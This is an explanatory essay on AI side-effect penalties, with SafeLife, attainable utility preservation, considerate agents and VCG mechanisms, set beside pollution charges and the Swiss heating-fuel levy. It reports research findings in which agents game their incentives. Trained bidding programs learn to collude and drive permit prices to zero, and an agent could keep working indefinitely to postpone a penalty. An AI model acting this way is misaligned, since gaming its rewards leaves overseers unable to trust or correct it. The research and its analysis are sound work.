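The simple penalty on changed cells did well in the first three tasks because those levels change little on their own. The agent caused almost every difference from the start, and many of the differences were damage to green cells. In the last task new cells kept appearing, and the penalty counted those too. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting-state baseline caused the same problem in the sushi restaurant, which is a much smaller world.

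Attainable utility preservation was the only penalty that reduced side effects in all four tasks without a large loss of reward. It increased the reward in two of them, although Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that an agent must always give up some reward to avoid side effects. That may still be true of an agent that already plays perfectly. Turner and colleagues think the penalty may have given a learning agent useful information about the task, but they didn't establish why the reward increased.

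Turner and colleagues adjusted the settings on the first task only and reused them on the rest. Side-effect scores ranged from 28 to 75 per cent, which gives some idea of how well one λ carries over between tasks. Results also varied between randomly generated sets of levels. In a separate experiment on the first task, the same settings left just over half the side effects instead of 28 per cent. The agents were scored on the levels where they had trained. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but the penalty always kept them below those of the unpenalized agent.

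Two other results suggest that nobody fully understood the method. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked badly. The choice of random goal also mattered. When the researchers skipped the neural network and used a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels, side effects fell by 48 per cent in the last task but only slightly in the other three.

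### What the designers had to supply

None of these agents received a list of harms, and the SafeLife agent avoided damage to green cells that nobody had told it about. This is real evidence that a penalty can protect something without a price for it. But the designers did supply a good deal else:

| | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues, grid worlds | Turner and colleagues, SafeLife |
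|---|---|---|---|
| Safe way to do nothing | A "do nothing" move | The same | The same |
| Prediction of what follows | Perfect model of the room | Perfect model, nine steps ahead | Learned values, one step ahead |
| Description of the world | A list of every state | The same | Picture compressed to one number |
| What the agent must stay able to do | Reach every state, or achieve a set of goals | Achieve 30 random goals | Achieve one random goal |
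| λ | Best of eight values in each room | 0.67 | Rises from 0.001 to 0.1 |

Doing nothing was always safe in these tests, but it isn't in a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it let go of the wheel at any point, the car would leave the road, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but only for driving. Lindner and colleagues point out that going back to the inaction baseline doesn't help if a person hands over the wheel at full speed, because the car is already moving when the comparison begins.

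The simulated futures have the same weakness because the agent in them acts once and then stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, which looks disastrous if the agent can do nothing afterward to land safely. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. That makes the forecast more realistic, but the designer then has to trust the agent's own plans when judging whether the first action is safe.

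**Chaotic environments** can make every action appear to have an enormous impact, as with the agent that alters the weather by crossing a room. A λ low enough to let such an agent move may also let it do serious damage. Lindner and colleagues think this matters most when ordinary actions such as walking have these wide effects. If only unusual actions such as firing a weapon do, the penalty interferes little with normal work. They also expect the problem to grow as agents get better at prediction, since a better forecaster will trace more distant consequences to each action. They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with one remedy, which is to compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Crossing a room may change which day it rains next month without changing the chance of a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this into a working penalty.

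SafeLife is chaotic too, and attainable utility preservation did well there, even with cells appearing at random. Its auxiliary goal provided a measure of impact coarse enough to filter out most of the noise. A measure that coarse can also miss damage, because, as Turner and colleagues note, an agent may affect distant parts of a world without changing how well it could achieve its auxiliary goals.

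λ had a narrow usable range in SafeLife. The agent worked well with a final value of 0.1, became more conservative at 0.5, and stopped moving entirely at still higher values. Raising λ too fast also makes the agent stop moving, because until it has learned to do the job carefully, it can avoid the penalty only by doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggested giving each state its own weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. These weights would serve the same purpose as the weights on each pollutant in a waste-water charge. With equal weights, losing the ability to reach a state in which the factory is on fire counts as much as losing the ability to reach one in which it is running.

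### The argument over values

AI researchers have argued, mostly on LessWrong and related forums, about whether an impact measure can be useful without drawing on human values at all. The case for trying is that the penalty should be independent of the reward. A designer who could write down human values correctly would put them in the reward and wouldn't need a penalty. The penalty is there in case the reward gets those values wrong, so if the designer builds both from the same estimate of human values, one mistake can make both fail.

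By 2021, Krakovna had come to think that an impact measure probably can't be both free of values and useful, a point she credited to another researcher, Rohin Shah. She said this in an interview with the podcast AXRP, after the host, Daniel Filan, asked what separates deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city from other effects on the weather, except that people care about it more.

A designer can easily write a penalty that meets any two of the three requirements. Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 point from the task and loses 2 points for taking any action. This penalty makes no reference to human values and prevents every disaster the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never does anything useful. With no penalty, the agent is useful and the designer doesn't have to specify human values, but the agent isn't safe. A penalty based on a complete account of human values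 could make the agent both safe and useful, but the designer would have to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

If people had valued human superiority at the board game Go above almost everything else, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe. An impact measure that ignores values must give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so it must either forbid a harmless program in our world or allow a catastrophe in the other.

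Defenders reply that human goals aren't like that. The disasters people fear, such as wars and ruined ecosystems, make many things harder to do, so a measure based on many goals should register them. This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original claim because it relies on a fact about what people value, namely that they seldom stake everything on something a small event can destroy. The penalty then still uses some information about values, though much less than a price list does, and many defenders accept that.

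Others doubted that the research would help with powerful AI. Oliver Habryka, who assessed a grant for Turner's work, wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems, and that he was instead endorsing Turner's way of doing research. Turner quoted this in a question on LessWrong, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* is also sceptical of Turner's suggestion that an impact measure might restrain a powerful agent without any assumptions about its objective.

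Even a perfect measure of harm can't make up for a bad reward. If the designer has overvalued the task tenfold, the agent will do up to ten times as much harm as the task is worth, even though it is penalized correctly for all of it. A corrective price normally avoids this problem because the baker's £10 is a real gain to the baker, whereas an AI agent's 10 points are only what its designer wrote down. The risk of overvaluing the task is a reason to set λ higher than the harm alone would justify, but how much higher depends on how wrong the reward is, which the designer doesn't know.

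The most common practical objection is that an agent that minimises its side effects will also minimise the good ones. The plant's free carbon capture is an extreme case. More often, the good effect is the reason for the task. People rescue a vase so that it will still be there tomorrow, but the agent is rewarded only for taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers can't attach a reward to every consequence of a finished job, and the penalty applies to those they leave out as it does to any other change.

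Defenders mostly accept this and answer that early systems need only be safe and useful enough. A designer could reserve the penalty for agents with limited jobs, or for testing, when nobody yet knows what a new agent will do, and relax it as evidence builds up. Missing a pleasant surprise usually does less harm than making an irreversible mistake. That seems right for a cleaning robot but is less convincing for an agent whose job is to change the world a great deal, such as one that develops medicines, because a λ low enough to permit the job may also permit an equally large disaster.

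It also assumes that developers will keep the penalty switched on. Turner and colleagues warn in their SafeLife paper that developers may cut corners on safety to stay competitive if a penalty makes an agent less effective. The developer bears the whole loss of performance, but much of the harm the penalty prevents would fall on other people.

### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use most of these parts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a do-nothing baseline as typical of work on side effects. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) goes back to using the starting state as the baseline. Its agents learn separate skills, each of which should change certain features of the world and leave the rest alone. The designer chooses which features a skill may change, and the agent is penalized for changing any others. Each feature's weight depends on how widely it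 can vary, so that one with a large range doesn't dominate. This makes features with different units comparable, but it doesn't account for their importance, since a feature's range has nothing to do with how much anyone minds if it changes. The researchers set λ by hand, at 10 for two of their algorithms and 2 for the third.

*RLVP* (2026) found the same problem with inaction when it penalized rule violations that a program can check. When agents were trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". The best results came from keeping the task reward as the main incentive and pairing the penalty with credit for properly doing what was required.

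Two other successors reintroduce values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which the agent identifies by imagining other situations and estimating how good each state would be in them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to modern AI agents, including ones that write software. They object that the original requires the best possible values for every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version adjusts λ automatically in response to observed harm.

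Overman and Bayati replace random goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple hand-written checks. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. A score far above the alternative's therefore adds as much to the penalty as one equally far below it. But each overseer assesses something a person chose rather than a random goal, such as whether the agent is staying within its assignment, and the penalty is only as good as those assessments.

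## Agents that estimate or ask what others value

Attainable utility preservation protects a neighbour's flower bed only if trampling it would change how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals, regardless of how much the neighbour minds. Several researchers have therefore put some knowledge of what other people value back into the agent's reward. The agent can start with a rough estimate, infer preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings, ask its user, or be penalised for harm at the values the affected parties report.

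### Considerate agents

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, designed an agent whose reward depends partly on how well others can do in the same place after it has finished its own job and left. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the design with the example of a robot cook in a student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk for anyone who might need it, and keep ingredients apart for students with severe allergies.

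The robot doesn't have to know who will come in next. Its designer gives it a list of possible value functions and a probability for each. A value function V(s) is the total reward that somebody can expect from then on if the agent leaves the world in state s. One function on the list might belong to a student who wants milk and another to a student with a nut allergy. Leaving out discounting, the agent receives

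α₁ · (its own reward) + α₂ · F

where F combines the value functions on the list. Alamdari and her co-authors call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and with α₁ = 0, it ignores its own task.

Suppose an act benefits the agent by 3, harms one neighbour by 4 and benefits another by 5. If the agent adds up all the gains and losses, the act scores 3 − 4 + 5 = +4, so the agent goes ahead. If it counts its own gain and its neighbours' losses but ignores their gains, the act scores 3 − 4 = −1, so it doesn't.

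These sums give each neighbour full weight. But the formula for F takes an average over the list, so if each neighbour has a probability of ½, α₂ has to be 2 to produce the same scores. At α₂ = 1, the loss-only rule allows the act:

| Rule | F | Score at α₂ = 1 | Score at α₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Average of V(end) | +3.5 | +4 |
| Worst case | Lowest V(end) on the list | −1 | −5 |
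| Loss-only | Average of V(end) or V(start), whichever is lower | +1 | −1 |

The expected-value rule works like Pigou's tax and subsidy together, and it allows the act because people are better off in total. The loss-only rule works like the tax without the subsidy. It blocks the act, which spares one neighbour a loss of 4 but forgoes a total gain of 4. That may still be sensible if the designer doubts the agent's estimate of the benefits. Neither rule compensates a neighbour who loses.

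The worst-case rule depends on how well off people are, as well as on who gains and loses. If the neighbour who gains 5 had started at −10, the act would raise the lowest value on the list from −10 to −5, and the agent would go ahead. The loss-only rule can also allow harm. It compares each person's overall position, so an agent may trample a neighbour's flowers if it also does him a favour of equal value.

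#### What the coefficient buys

Alamdari and colleagues tested the design in a grid world based on the computer game Minecraft. Two agents each have to fetch wood and a hammer, enter a factory and build a box. Each loses 1 point per step, and they share the only key to the factory. The first agent chooses how to act, while the second follows a fixed routine. When both are in the room at once, the results depend on α₂ as follows:

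| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other agent go first |

Both thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ is above 1/90. Letting the other agent go first loses an agent 8 points and saves the other 8, so an agent does it once α₂ is above 1. The caring coefficient is the most reward the agent will give up for each point others gain, and a value of 1 corresponds to a corrective price equal to the harm. The first agent can be far too selfish and still return the key, just as the chemical plant's regulator could badly misjudge the toxic charge and still get the right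 process.

A coefficient can also be too high. In another room, Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest way to the exit. The agent walks through the garden if its coefficient for Alice is 0 and goes around if it is 1. At 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces a third person, Bob, to take the longer way. Spending 50 points to prevent a loss of 20 makes sense only if the agent values Alice's points much more than its own.

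In a third test, the agent has finished playing with a doll and must leave it for the next player, who may come in through any of several entrances. With the expected-value rule, the agent puts the doll near most of the entrances. With the worst-case rule, it shortens the walk from the furthest entrance. With the loss-only rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one possible player walk further.

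These tests show that the formulas produce the intended behaviour when given the right value functions. Alamdari and her co-authors don't try to obtain realistic ones, though they suggest watching the environment, running simulations or asking a crowd. They also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If Alice's garden were worth 200 points to her on one scale and 20 on another, the agent would need to know which scale to use before deciding about the fence. Money gives a tax office a common scale, although a pound matters more to a poor neighbour than to a rich one.

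The design can also give the agent a reason never to finish. Other people's prospects affect its reward only when it finishes, so a robot that has ruined the kitchen might keep cooking indefinitely to put off the penalty. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best plan does end if every step reduces the agent's total reward, the agent doesn't discount the future, and it always has some way to finish.

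### Inferring preferences from a room

People leave evidence of what they value in the places where they live. Amodei and his co-authors had earlier treated this as a reason to avoid disturbing things in general. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used the evidence to work out which things matter.

In their example, another Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times. If she didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of breaking it on each crossing, it would have survived with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she cares and avoids it 95 per cent of the time, that probability is about 60 per cent. An intact vase is therefore about 600 times as likely if she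 cares. The robot can't learn whether she cares about the carpet if walking on it leaves no mark, because it would look clean whether or not she avoided it.

The algorithm does this for every feature of the room at once. For each possible set of preferences, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room as the robot finds it. It then picks the preferences that make this state of the room most likely and adds them to the designer's reward, with a weight λ to balance the two. It needs a correct model of how the room works, a hand-written list of the room's features and an estimate of how long Alice has been there. It also assumes that she usually acts in her own interest and makes mistakes mainly when they do her little harm.

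Shah and colleagues compared the method with two impact penalties and with the written reward alone, tuning λ for each:

| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to harvest, with no task reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
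| Train needs a battery, and the reward mentions it | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward doesn't mention it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second test, the robot penalized for changing features stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery tests show why it helps to know why things are as they are. An impact penalty treats putting a battery in the train as a side effect. The inferring robot saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, concluded that Alice wanted it to run, and replaced the train's battery when it ran low. It also wrongly concluded that she disliked batteries, because the evidence barely distinguished the two explanations, but this did no harm.

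The last test exposes a serious weakness. Alice had never had a reason to go near the distant vase, so the robot couldn't infer from the intact vase that she cared about it, and broke it. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. Overestimating how long she had been in the room also helped the robot learn what to leave alone. But it made the robot less willing to harvest apples, because it inferred that she didn't want them much if she had picked only two in that time.

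The method also misses good conditions that nobody created. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. They think this gap matters little for household robots but could matter more for more capable systems. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later simplified the idea by treating the state of the room as the person's choice among all its possible states.

For externalities, the larger problem is that the robot may infer people's preferences from choices they didn't make. Shah and colleagues model one person who arranges a room to suit herself. A robot that saw soot on the washing in the baker's street might conclude that the neighbours didn't mind it, when the soot came from the choices of the baker, who had no reason to consider their laundry. The inference works best for harms that people have already prevented, such as broken vases, and could mislead the robot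 about harms that they have had to put up with.

### Asking the user

A robot that isn't sure whether it may move a box can ask the user, but a user asked about every object in the building will soon stop answering. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out which questions are worth asking.

Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone, and those whose status it doesn't know. It leaves the unknown ones alone until somebody tells it that it may change them. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The other good routes go through a door the robot would have to open, and two of them also require moving a box. The robot would have no reason to touch a second box and a second door, whatever the user allowed.

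To find the useful questions, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change anything. This plan uses the carpet. The robot then rules out the carpet and plans again, which brings in the door and the first box. It repeats this until no new features appear. Only the carpet, one door and two boxes matter. These four features give 16 combinations of permissions, and the algorithm avoids replanning for 11 of them by reusing plans it has already found.

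If the robot may interrupt the user only once, it has to choose among the remaining questions. Suppose it knows a safe route that takes 10 minutes, while crossing the carpet would take 4 and going through the door would take 7. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed the door, so the robot misses a saving of 3 minutes. If it asks about the door, the user might say no but have allowed the carpet, and the robot would miss a saving of 6 minutes. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks the question with the smaller worst-case missed saving, or regret, which here is the one about the carpet.

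This rule is convenient because it needs no estimate of how likely the user is to agree, but it can waste the question on a side effect the user will probably refuse. Most people might refuse to let the robot dirty a white carpet but happily let it open a door. A sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), gives the robot such estimates for a different problem, in which it starts with no safe route and the goal is to ask as few questions as possible.

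Suppose both of a robot's possible routes cross the same carpet, and one also requires moving a box while the other requires opening a door. The user allows the carpet with a probability of 50 per cent, and each of the others with a probability of 60 per cent. A robot that asks about the carpet first needs 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for one that starts with the box or the door. Although the user is less likely to agree to the carpet, a refusal there rules out both routes.

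Zhang and colleagues report that their 2018 method ran much faster than a more exhaustive search in simulated navigation and chose much better questions than the best known shortcut did. The 2020 method chose nearly optimal questions with much less computation than finding the optimal ones would take. Both methods assume that the robot and the user describe the surroundings in the same terms and that the user's answers are correct.

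In price terms, this robot charges itself nothing for changing a permitted feature and an unlimited amount for changing any other. It would therefore walk for an hour to avoid opening a door, even if the user would barely mind the door being opened. The unlimited charge on unknown features resembles a very high default rate. Asking the user a question resembles testing an unassessed substance in a laboratory, since both are worthwhile only if the answer could change the plan.

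The user may also be the wrong person to ask. If the carpet belongs to a neighbour, the user loses nothing by letting the robot dirty it. Dealing with externalities requires asking the people who bear them, and they may have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

### Charging for reported losses

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, apply an established economic answer to AI agents. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, every party reports how much each possible decision is worth to it. The mechanism picks the decision with the highest total. Each party then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

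payment = (the best total the others could have had without it) − (the total the others get now)

In Ng and colleagues' example, two agents stand at the entrance to a narrow tunnel with treasure at the end. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second, and only one of them can enter. The mechanism sends in the first agent. Without the first agent, the second would have gained 90, so the first pays 90 and has a net gain of 10. The second pays nothing because its presence doesn't reduce what the first agent gets from the treasure.

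Neither agent can do better by lying. If the first reports 150, it still wins and pays 90. If it reports 80, it loses the treasure and the 10 it would have gained. If the second reports 110, it wins but pays 100 for something worth 90 to it.

After its payment, a party is left with its true value for the decision, plus the values the others reported for that decision, minus an amount its own report can't affect. It therefore wants the decision that maximises its true value plus the others' reported values. The mechanism chooses the decision that maximises the sum of all reported values, so the party gets the decision it wants by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

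#### The baker's street

The same mechanism can reproduce a corrective price without an official estimate of the harm. If the baker reports hourly earnings of £10, £8, £6, £4 and £2, and the neighbours report that smoke costs them £5 an hour in washing, the mechanism sets three hours of baking. If the neighbours are treated as a single party, the baker pays the £15 they lose, since without him they would have had no smoke. He would pay the same under a tax of £5 an hour.

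But the neighbours have to pay as well. Without them, the baker would have run the oven for five hours and earned £30. Their presence reduces this to £24, so they pay the £6 difference, on top of their £15 washing bill. This payment removes their incentive to exaggerate. If they reported a loss of £9 an hour, the baker would stop after one hour and their washing would cost only £5, but their payment would rise to £20, leaving them £4 worse off than if they had told the truth.

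The mechanism can't pass the baker's £15 on to the neighbours. If it did, they could report a loss of £5.90 an hour, and he would still bake for three hours but owe them £17.70. Ng and colleagues mention versions in which the payments add up to zero, but those need a different payment rule. In the standard version, the money goes to whoever runs the mechanism.

It may seem unfair to charge people for cleaner air. Ng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a seller who keeps her own goods because she values them more than the buyer does. The standard rule charges her what the buyer would have gained, as if she had taken the goods from him. They suggest two solutions, both of which require the mechanism to subsidise the trade. The usual guarantee that nobody loses by taking part also assumes that every decision is worth at least zero to everyone, but a decision that allows smoke can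 be worth less than zero to the people who breathe it. The mechanism still needs a baseline for who had a right to what, as do damages for an oil spill.

#### Decisions that follow one another

When AI agents must make many decisions in a row, Ng and colleagues have each agent submit new values at every step, equal to its expected future rewards minus its expected future payments. To calculate these values exactly, an agent must fully know how the environment responds to every action and predict what the mechanism will charge. Even then, truthful reporting is its best choice only if all the other agents are truthful too, which is a weaker guarantee than for a single decision.

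In the tunnel example, the mechanism can send in the wrong agent if only one agent thinks ahead. Suppose the first agent expects to pay 90 for treasure worth 100, so it reports that entering is worth 10. The second ignores the first and reports 90. The mechanism then sends in the second agent for a payment of 10, although the treasure is worth more to the first. If both think ahead, they report 10 and 0, and the first agent goes in, as it should. Limited foresight can also distort reports. If the treasure is 100 steps away and an agent can see only 50, it will value entering at nothing. A short-sighted neighbour would likewise underestimate the harm from a slow poison.

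Ng and colleagues survey ways agents could learn approximate values from experience. They call the full-knowledge assumptions extreme and note that earlier research found truthfulness harder to achieve when agents have to learn what they want.

Agents can also cooperate to keep prices down. In a simulated auction of pollution permits, Ng and colleagues trained two programs to bid as oil refineries. When each program was rewarded for its own refinery's profit, the average permit price settled at $100, although the pollution cost $190 per permit in the example. When both were rewarded for their joint profit, they learned to bring the price down to zero without communicating. The bidders were all polluters, so the auction measured what the permits were worth to them, not the harm the pollution did to anyone else.

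Ng and colleagues argue that such a mechanism could restrain the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. As the damage grew, the other agents would place more value on stopping it, until their total exceeded the value of further paperclips. This requires the agents to be roughly balanced. If one agent's reported welfare outweighs everyone else's combined, the outcome will be the one that agent wants. Ng and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can force powerful agents to take part, except on platforms built for the purpose.

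### Those who can't report

A mechanism of this kind adds up only the values reported to it, so anyone who doesn't report counts as zero. Suppose a mine would earn 100 but poison a river, and people born 50 years from now would lose 300 as a result. They can't report, so the mechanism approves the mine and charges it nothing. Fish in the river would be left out for the same reason. The chemical plant's price list contained the same error when it omitted a substance nobody had assessed.

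A trustee could report for future people or animals, but the mechanism gives people a reason to report truthfully only when they bear the consequences themselves. A trustee who neither drinks the water nor makes the payments can report any figure without being affected, and one who makes the payments has a reason to understate the loss. Somebody must then check the figure against an independent estimate, such as a household survey or the social cost of carbon, even though the mechanism was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

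People's reports leave out harms they don't know about. If the plant's neighbours have never heard of the new chemical in their water, they will honestly report that its absence is worth nothing to them. The mechanism gives them a reason to report what they believe. In the standard case, it gives them no reason to find out whether the plant, which gains from their ignorance, could have told them more.

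A considerate agent can take into account those who can't speak for themselves, because its designer can add any value function to the list the agent considers. Alamdari and colleagues explicitly want such agents to consider passive parts of the environment, such as the climate and waterways. The designer then has to decide what a river's condition is worth and to whom, and can do so without the agreement of the people who live downstream.

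## Setting a limit on harm and adjusting the charge to meet it

A corrective price needs an estimate of the harm, whether from economists, a survey or the people harmed. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, proposed a way to charge for pollution without one. A government first sets a standard for how much pollution it will accept, such as a maximum concentration of sulphur dioxide in a city's air. It then charges every emitter the same rate per tonne, measures the air, and raises the rate until the air meets the standard. The standard is a harm ceiling, a chosen limit on how much or how often harm may occur, and it replaces an estimate of what the harm costs.

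They objected to Pigou's tax because "we do not know how to determine the dosages that it calls for". Pollution comes from a huge number of activities and affects many people, and much of the damage has no market price. The tax also has to equal the harm that one more unit does after everyone has adjusted to it. Suppose each unit of a factory's output does 50 cents of harm now, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had fitted smoke filters and made its other best adjustments. The correct tax is 20 cents, so the authority has to estimate the damage under conditions that don't exist yet. It could start at 50 cents and recalculate as pollution falls, but it would need a new estimate of the damage each time, and the tax might never settle. Checking whether the air meets a standard is much easier than making these estimates.

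### Finding the rate by trial

Suppose two factories each emit 6 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a month, and the city wants to halve the total from 12 tonnes to 6. Factory A can avoid its first tonne for £10, its second for £20, and so on up to £60 for the sixth. Factory B's costs are four times as high, starting at £40 and £80. The city doesn't know any of this. It tries one rate after another and measures the emissions:

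| Charge per tonne | A cuts | B cuts | Emissions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| £25 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| £45 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| £55 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

At £55 a tonne, the city meets its target and the factories spend £190 on cutting their emissions. If the city had ordered each factory to cut 3 tonnes, A would have spent £60 and B £240, or £300 in total. The charge puts most of the reduction where it is cheapest, because each factory stops cutting when its next tonne would cost more than £55 to avoid. Baumol and Oates cite a calculation for one case of water pollution in which a uniform charge would have cost about half as much as direct controls. This works even if the factories aren't maximising profit, because a firm that cares only about growth still wants to produce its goods as cheaply as possible.

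According to *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of these ideas, Kneese and Bower first suggested uniform taxes for meeting a standard in 1968, and Dales suggested tradable permits in the same year. If a city issues 6 tonnes' worth of permits and can enforce them, it meets its limit from the first day, and trading between the factories sets the price. A city that adjusts a charge instead has dirtier air until it finds the right rate.

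Either way, the limit itself may be wrong. If each tonne does only £20 of harm, the factories spend £190 to prevent £120 of it. If each tonne does £100, the city has stopped too soon, since A's last tonne and B's second were also worth cutting. The city can't tell which is true from the £55 charge, because the charge depends on the factories' costs and not on the harm to people's health. But by choosing this limit, the city has implicitly judged that a tonne does between £50 and £60 of harm, since A's fifth tonne cost £50 to avoid and its sixth would have cost £60.

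Baumol and Oates suggest that a city can use this information to revise its standard. If the standard turns out to be unexpectedly cheap to meet, for example, the community may want to tighten it. Good revisions would eventually bring pollution to the level that Pigou's tax would have produced, though each one requires some judgement of the harm. Baumol and Oates recommend standards only where pollution clearly does a lot of damage and can be reduced without huge resources. They think it would be "a kind of perverse perfectionism" to refuse to act in such cases because the limit might not be ideal.

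A limit also removes only part of the need to value harm. Baumol and Oates suggested charging for each gallon of waste water according to how much oxygen it uses up as it decays, but admitted in a footnote that some serious poisons use up none. Someone still has to decide how harmful a gram of poison is compared with a gram of sewage, as Germany does in the annex to its waste-water law.

### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

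Switzerland tied a carbon charge to emission targets in this way. In 2005 its government, the Federal Council, proposed a fixed levy of 35 francs a tonne on heating oil, natural gas and other fossil fuels burned for heat. Parliament preferred a levy that would start and rise only if emissions fell too slowly. The Swiss government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007) announced the first step. The target for 2006 was to cut emissions to at least 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they were only 4.6 per cent below, so a levy of 12 francs a tonne began in January 2008. It added about 3 cents to the price of a litre of heating oil.

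The later steps followed the same pattern. The *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* fixed the thresholds and rates from 2014 onwards:

| From January | Francs per tonne | Emissions, as a share of 1990 | Threshold for this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | 95.4% in 2006 | 94% |
| 2010 | 36 | About 90% in 2008 | 86.5% |
| 2014 | 60 | 82.5% in 2012 | 79% |
| 2016 | 84 | Above 78% in 2014 | 78% |
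| 2018 | 96 | About 75% in 2016 | 73% |
| 2022 | 120 | 69% in 2020 | 67% |

In 2016 and 2018 the size of the levy increase depended on how far emissions exceeded the target. Emissions between 76 and 78 per cent in 2014 would have raised the levy only to 72 francs. Emissions above 76 per cent in 2016 would have raised it directly to 120 francs, but Le News' *Tax to rise as Switzerland misses emissions target* (2017) reports that the country missed that year's target by 2.2 per cent, so the levy rose only to 96 francs. Swissinfo reported that, in the last miss, emissions were cut by 31 per cent when the rule required 33.

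The plan of 2007 also included a rate of 24 francs from 2009, to apply if emissions in 2007 had fallen by less than 10 per cent. It never took effect. According to *Emissionen von Treibhausgasen nach revidiertem CO2-Gesetz und Kyoto-Protokoll, 2. Verpflichtungsperiode (2013–2020)* (2015), from the federal environment office (BAFU in German, FOEN in English), emissions in 2007 were 13.5 per cent below 1990, but only 7.7 per cent below after a correction for the weather. Warm weather, rather than any change in how people heated their homes, seems to have prevented the increase. The levy's later thresholds used the corrected figures. The correction works as a baseline because it separates the effects of people's behaviour from those of the weather.

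FOEN's *Fact Sheet on the Impact Assessment and Evaluation of the CO2 Levy* (2018) estimates how much the levy reduced emissions by comparing actual emissions with two models of what would have happened without it. The estimates for 2015 range from 0.8 to 1.8 million tonnes, or 4.3 to 9.6 per cent of the emissions the levy covered. The higher figure includes some of the effect of other policies, and falls to about 1.3 million tonnes without that effect. Most of the reduction came from households, mainly because they replaced oil heating with gas or renewable energy.

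Even so, emissions were above the threshold at every check from 2012 to 2020. One reason may be that the rule worked slowly. Emissions in 2012 determined the rate for 2014, and a family with a working oil boiler is unlikely to replace it as soon as the rate changes. Larger or more frequent steps might have met the targets, but they would have made planning harder. According to the office (FOEN, 2021), the government fixed the steps in advance so that people and firms could plan their investments. Baumol and Oates had recommended advance notice for the same reason.

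Industry objected to paying more because the country as a whole had missed a target. In *Bund erhöht CO2-Abgabe, obwohl die Wirtschaft ihre Aufgaben gemacht hat* (2015), the business federation economiesuisse protested that more than 3,000 companies had cut their emissions by over 25 per cent since 1990, well beyond their own target of 20 per cent. A shared limit does mean that companies can face a higher rate even after meeting their own targets. But a company that has cut its emissions pays that rate on fewer tonnes, and Swiss companies could avoid the levy altogether by accepting a binding cap.

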